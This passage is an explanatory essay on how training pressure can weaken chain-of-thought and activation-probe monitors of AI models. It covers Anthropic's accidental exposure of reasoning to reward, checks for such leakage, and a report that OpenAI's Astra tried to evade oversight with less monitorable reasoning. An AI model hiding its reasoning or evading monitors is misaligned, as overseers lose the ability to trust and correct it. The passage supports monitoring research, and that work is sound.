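A laboratory can train on a monitoring signal even when it intends not to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate incident affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether avoiding this was a priority.

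Redwood Research estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours, for example by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. A more systematic check is to change only the reasoning in a sample and see whether the reward changes. The equivalent check for internals would be to change only a probe's output. If the reward changes, the probe is part of training, even if the developer didn't intend it to be.

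Redwood does not think these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models seem to reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It guesses that ordinary training on final answers also shapes the reasoning, because the models do not sharply separate the two. If so, a signal can still come under training pressure when it is kept out of the reward. This is consistent with the drift that Taufeeque and colleagues found without a probe penalty.

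TNW (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that OpenAI calls this an open research priority. In July 2025, around forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning and to publish the results and methods in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They also wanted developers to consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

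All of these incidents involved written reasoning, so they do not show whether any laboratory uses activations to train its production models. Researchers disagree about how hard that would be. Some expect that changing heavily optimised training systems would be so much trouble that laboratories would do it only for a large benefit. Others think a competent engineer could add a probe to the reward in a few days, since the system only has to run the finished text through the model again and record the probe's output. Passing gradients through the probe would take more work.

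If a laboratory used activations this way, it would need to report in its system card which network the probe read and which monitors it had kept out of training. Without this, an outside reader could not tell whether a low deception score reflected an honest model or a probe that training had weakened.
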